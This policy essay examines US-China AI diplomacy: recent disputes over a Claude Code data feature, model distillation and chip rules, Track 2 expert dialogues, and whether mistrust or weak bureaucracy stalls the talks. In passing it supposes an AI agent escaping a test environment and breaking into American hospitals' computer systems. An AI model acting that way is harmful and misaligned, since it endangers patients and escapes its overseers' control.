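Three disputes have already tested the AI talks, one from the summer and two from the autumn.

On 8 July a vulnerability database affiliated with China's industry ministry warned of a "security backdoor" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. ChinaTechNews' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026) reports the allegation that some versions could send users' locations and identifiers to Anthropic without their consent. Alibaba had told employees a week earlier that it would ban the tool. An engineer who worked on it called the feature an anti-abuse experiment that would be rolled back, according to Pakistan Today's *China warns of backdoor in Anthropic Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic replied that it had never authorised anyone in China to use Claude Code, as Chow (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits back after China warns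 of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks*.

Both accounts could be true. Software that looks for people evading a ban has to collect some information about who or where they are, and the people it finds may reasonably call that spying. With a working channel, Chinese officials could have asked Washington about the feature before publishing the warning, or at least the same day.

On 8 September the FBI, the NSA and CISA accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale "distillation", or training their own models on American models' answers. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies described developers sharing premium subscriptions bought in bulk, and thought the Chinese government probably knew. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that Beijing called the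 accusations unfounded and, in the same reply, said the two countries should cooperate more on AI.

The first AI talks went ahead 12 days later, but the advisory could make it harder to staff working-level talks. Moonshot and Z.ai build some of the models American testers most want to understand, and the companies' engineers would now be meeting with agencies that have publicly accused their employers of copying.

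The US Commerce Department issued its new chip rule on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia. The rule requires data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). It also imposes extra licensing on sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. China's Foreign Ministry said the rule ran counter to common understandings between the two countries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026), and its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures (EconoTimes, *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule*, 2026).

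Trump and Xi still met three days later. Trump opposed global AI rules in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). It is unclear whether the November round of the Dialogue took place, so the chip rule may have delayed it.

None of the three disputes stopped the leaders from talking, which is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy because both presidents wanted to protect the trade truce. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the chip curbs, an unfinished tariff deal and changing politics in Washington to strain that truce. All three disputes were also about technology. A large arms sale to Taiwan would be a much harder test of the incident channel, since the maritime talks stopped over Taiwan.

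Xiao, of Tsinghua CISS, suggests that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. That would ease tension at the talks, but it would also let China delay an American measure by agreeing to a meeting. Washington could instead give Beijing a day's notice of such measures and confirm then that the technical group would meet as planned.

### What Track 2 can carry

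When officials stop talking, experts outside government can often continue. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua CISS have run a dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. It has held 12 rounds, through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American administration, according to Yaqi Li's *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026). Private foundations fund the dialogue, so neither government can end it by cutting a budget.

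The dialogue has produced a glossary that lists American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. The two institutions published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026. Official drafters could use it immediately as a starting point for joint guidelines, which would save the governments some of the work.

Track 2 talks can also show officials whether a subject is worth raising. Two weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, three American researchers and policy specialists went to China to discuss loss of control. In *Ahead of Beijing* (2026), Kelly, Beall and Elmgren write that they found a basis for a structured dialogue. Such groups could practice responding to an invented incident while the official desks were out of contact, then give each government their notes.

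Unofficial contacts could do much less in a real incident. Suppose the incident channel is suspended when the Chinese agent gets into the American hospitals. A professor at Tsinghua might know whom to call at the CAC and might even pass on the addresses. But the professor can't inspect the Hangzhou company's logs, order it to stop the agent, or speak for the Chinese government. American officials would have a message from a private person and would still have to guess what Beijing intended.

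Track 2 also can't bring back official talks by itself. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* credits the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue with helping to prepare the 2024 Geneva meeting. The experts kept meeting after Geneva, but the governments didn't resume their own talks until Trump and Xi decided to.

Li thinks the research rarely reaches policymakers because its authors have few routes into government. In the United States, foundations concerned with AI safety fund most of the Track 2 work, while Congress hears mainly from think tanks that focus on competition with China. There is no established way to get the glossary's definitions to NIST's standards writers. Chinese researchers are closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but leaves foreigners unsure whether they are hearing a scientist's opinion or an official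 line. Li proposes appointing liaisons between the Track 2 groups and the two standards bodies, NIST and TC260. This would cost little and need no diplomatic agreement.

Li probably overestimates how well these contacts withstand politics. Xiao, whose centre runs the Chinese half of the Brookings dialogue, writes that researchers have fewer and fewer opportunities to meet. Some researchers worry that taking part could make future travel harder. Foundation money can't help a scientist who is refused a visa or decides not to apply for one. Xiao recommends meeting online or in third countries.

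### Weak bureaucracy or mistrust

The maritime agreement fits poorly with Asia Society's view that the gap between expertise and authority makes talks hard to sustain. Both militaries understood ships and aircraft, and their commanders could give orders to the crews, yet China suspended the talks for 20 months.

Earlier military contacts followed the same pattern. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, a 2015 report for Congress, describes how China repeatedly suspended contacts, including after American arms sales to Taiwan in 2008 and 2010. China could then use the timing of its return as leverage. The United States has also cut contacts, after the Tiananmen crackdown in 1989 and after the Hainan collision. The report includes the view that the two militaries' main problem is competing interests rather than misunderstanding. If that is also true of AI, better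 staff would help the two governments understand their disagreement but not resolve it.

Some critics argue that the talks help China more than the United States. Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, summarises their case that China has reason to concede very little and that long negotiations delay changes it dislikes. Technical exchanges could also be lopsided, because American testers will teach more than they learn if they are ahead. Semafor quoted Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, as fearing that an AI channel would lead to intellectual property theft, while Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported talks. This disagreement matters because Congress would have to approve any budget line.

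Cai Cuihong of Fudan University insists on reciprocity and says China would not accept a passive role in risk assessments that Washington defines alone, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China.

Kimmel replies that the critics' complaints don't rule out cooperation on safety. Export controls can stay in the economic talks, and the United States can respond on its own to disputes that will never be settled, such as censorship. The safety talks can then cover dangers to both countries, especially AI that helps people make biological or chemical weapons. Elmgren and Koh add that a voluntary channel used only for communication gives neither side an advantage. Their argument is convincing for incident warnings but weaker for exchanges of testing methods, where the more advanced side gives up more. Still, China can gain from those exchanges without the United States losing. If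 a Chinese laboratory learns to keep its AI agents inside a test environment, fewer of them will get into the computer systems of American hospitals.

The military record gives some support to the critics' fear about delay, but the events of autumn 2026 do not. Washington published the distillation advisory shortly before the first AI talks and the chip rule shortly before the leaders met, so if China hoped to hold off American measures by talking, it didn't succeed.

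Xiao accepts part of each explanation. She considers the main obstacles to cooperation on misuse by non-state actors "less technical than political", but she also says both governments still need to build significant capacity. Future events could show whether politics or lack of capacity is the bigger problem.

| What to watch | If weak bureaucracy is the main problem | If mistrust or rivalry is the main problem |
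|---|---|---|
| Timing of failures | Replies are late even in quiet months | Replies stop after a political dispute |
| Effect of more staff | Faster and fuller replies | Little change |
| Steps that cost almost nothing, such as naming a contact | Both sides take them soon | One or both keep putting them off |
| Gaps in shared information | Officials don't have the facts at home either | Officials have the facts and withhold them |

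The evidence so far is mixed on whether these arrangements fail because of mistrust or bureaucratic problems. In August 2022, China stopped talks on military safety and on climate change at the same time, which suggests mistrust, because the two subjects had quite different staffs. Either explanation could account for the end of the Geneva talks. Neither government has said who will staff the incident channel. Choosing a duty officer and exchanging phone numbers takes an afternoon, so if the governments haven't done it even privately, lack of interest or trust is a likelier reason than bureaucracy.

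Mistrust therefore seems to determine whether the two sides meet at all, while weak bureaucracy limits what they can do when they meet. Asia Society's claim is most useful when both leaders say they want the talks, as they do now, and explains much less about a crisis over Taiwan.

The governments could learn more by having each desk send the other an unannounced message on a quiet weekday and another in the week after the next serious dispute. If a desk takes nine hours to reply on the quiet day, it needs more people or clearer orders. If it replies within ten minutes that day but never replies after the dispute, hiring more staff won't fix the problem.
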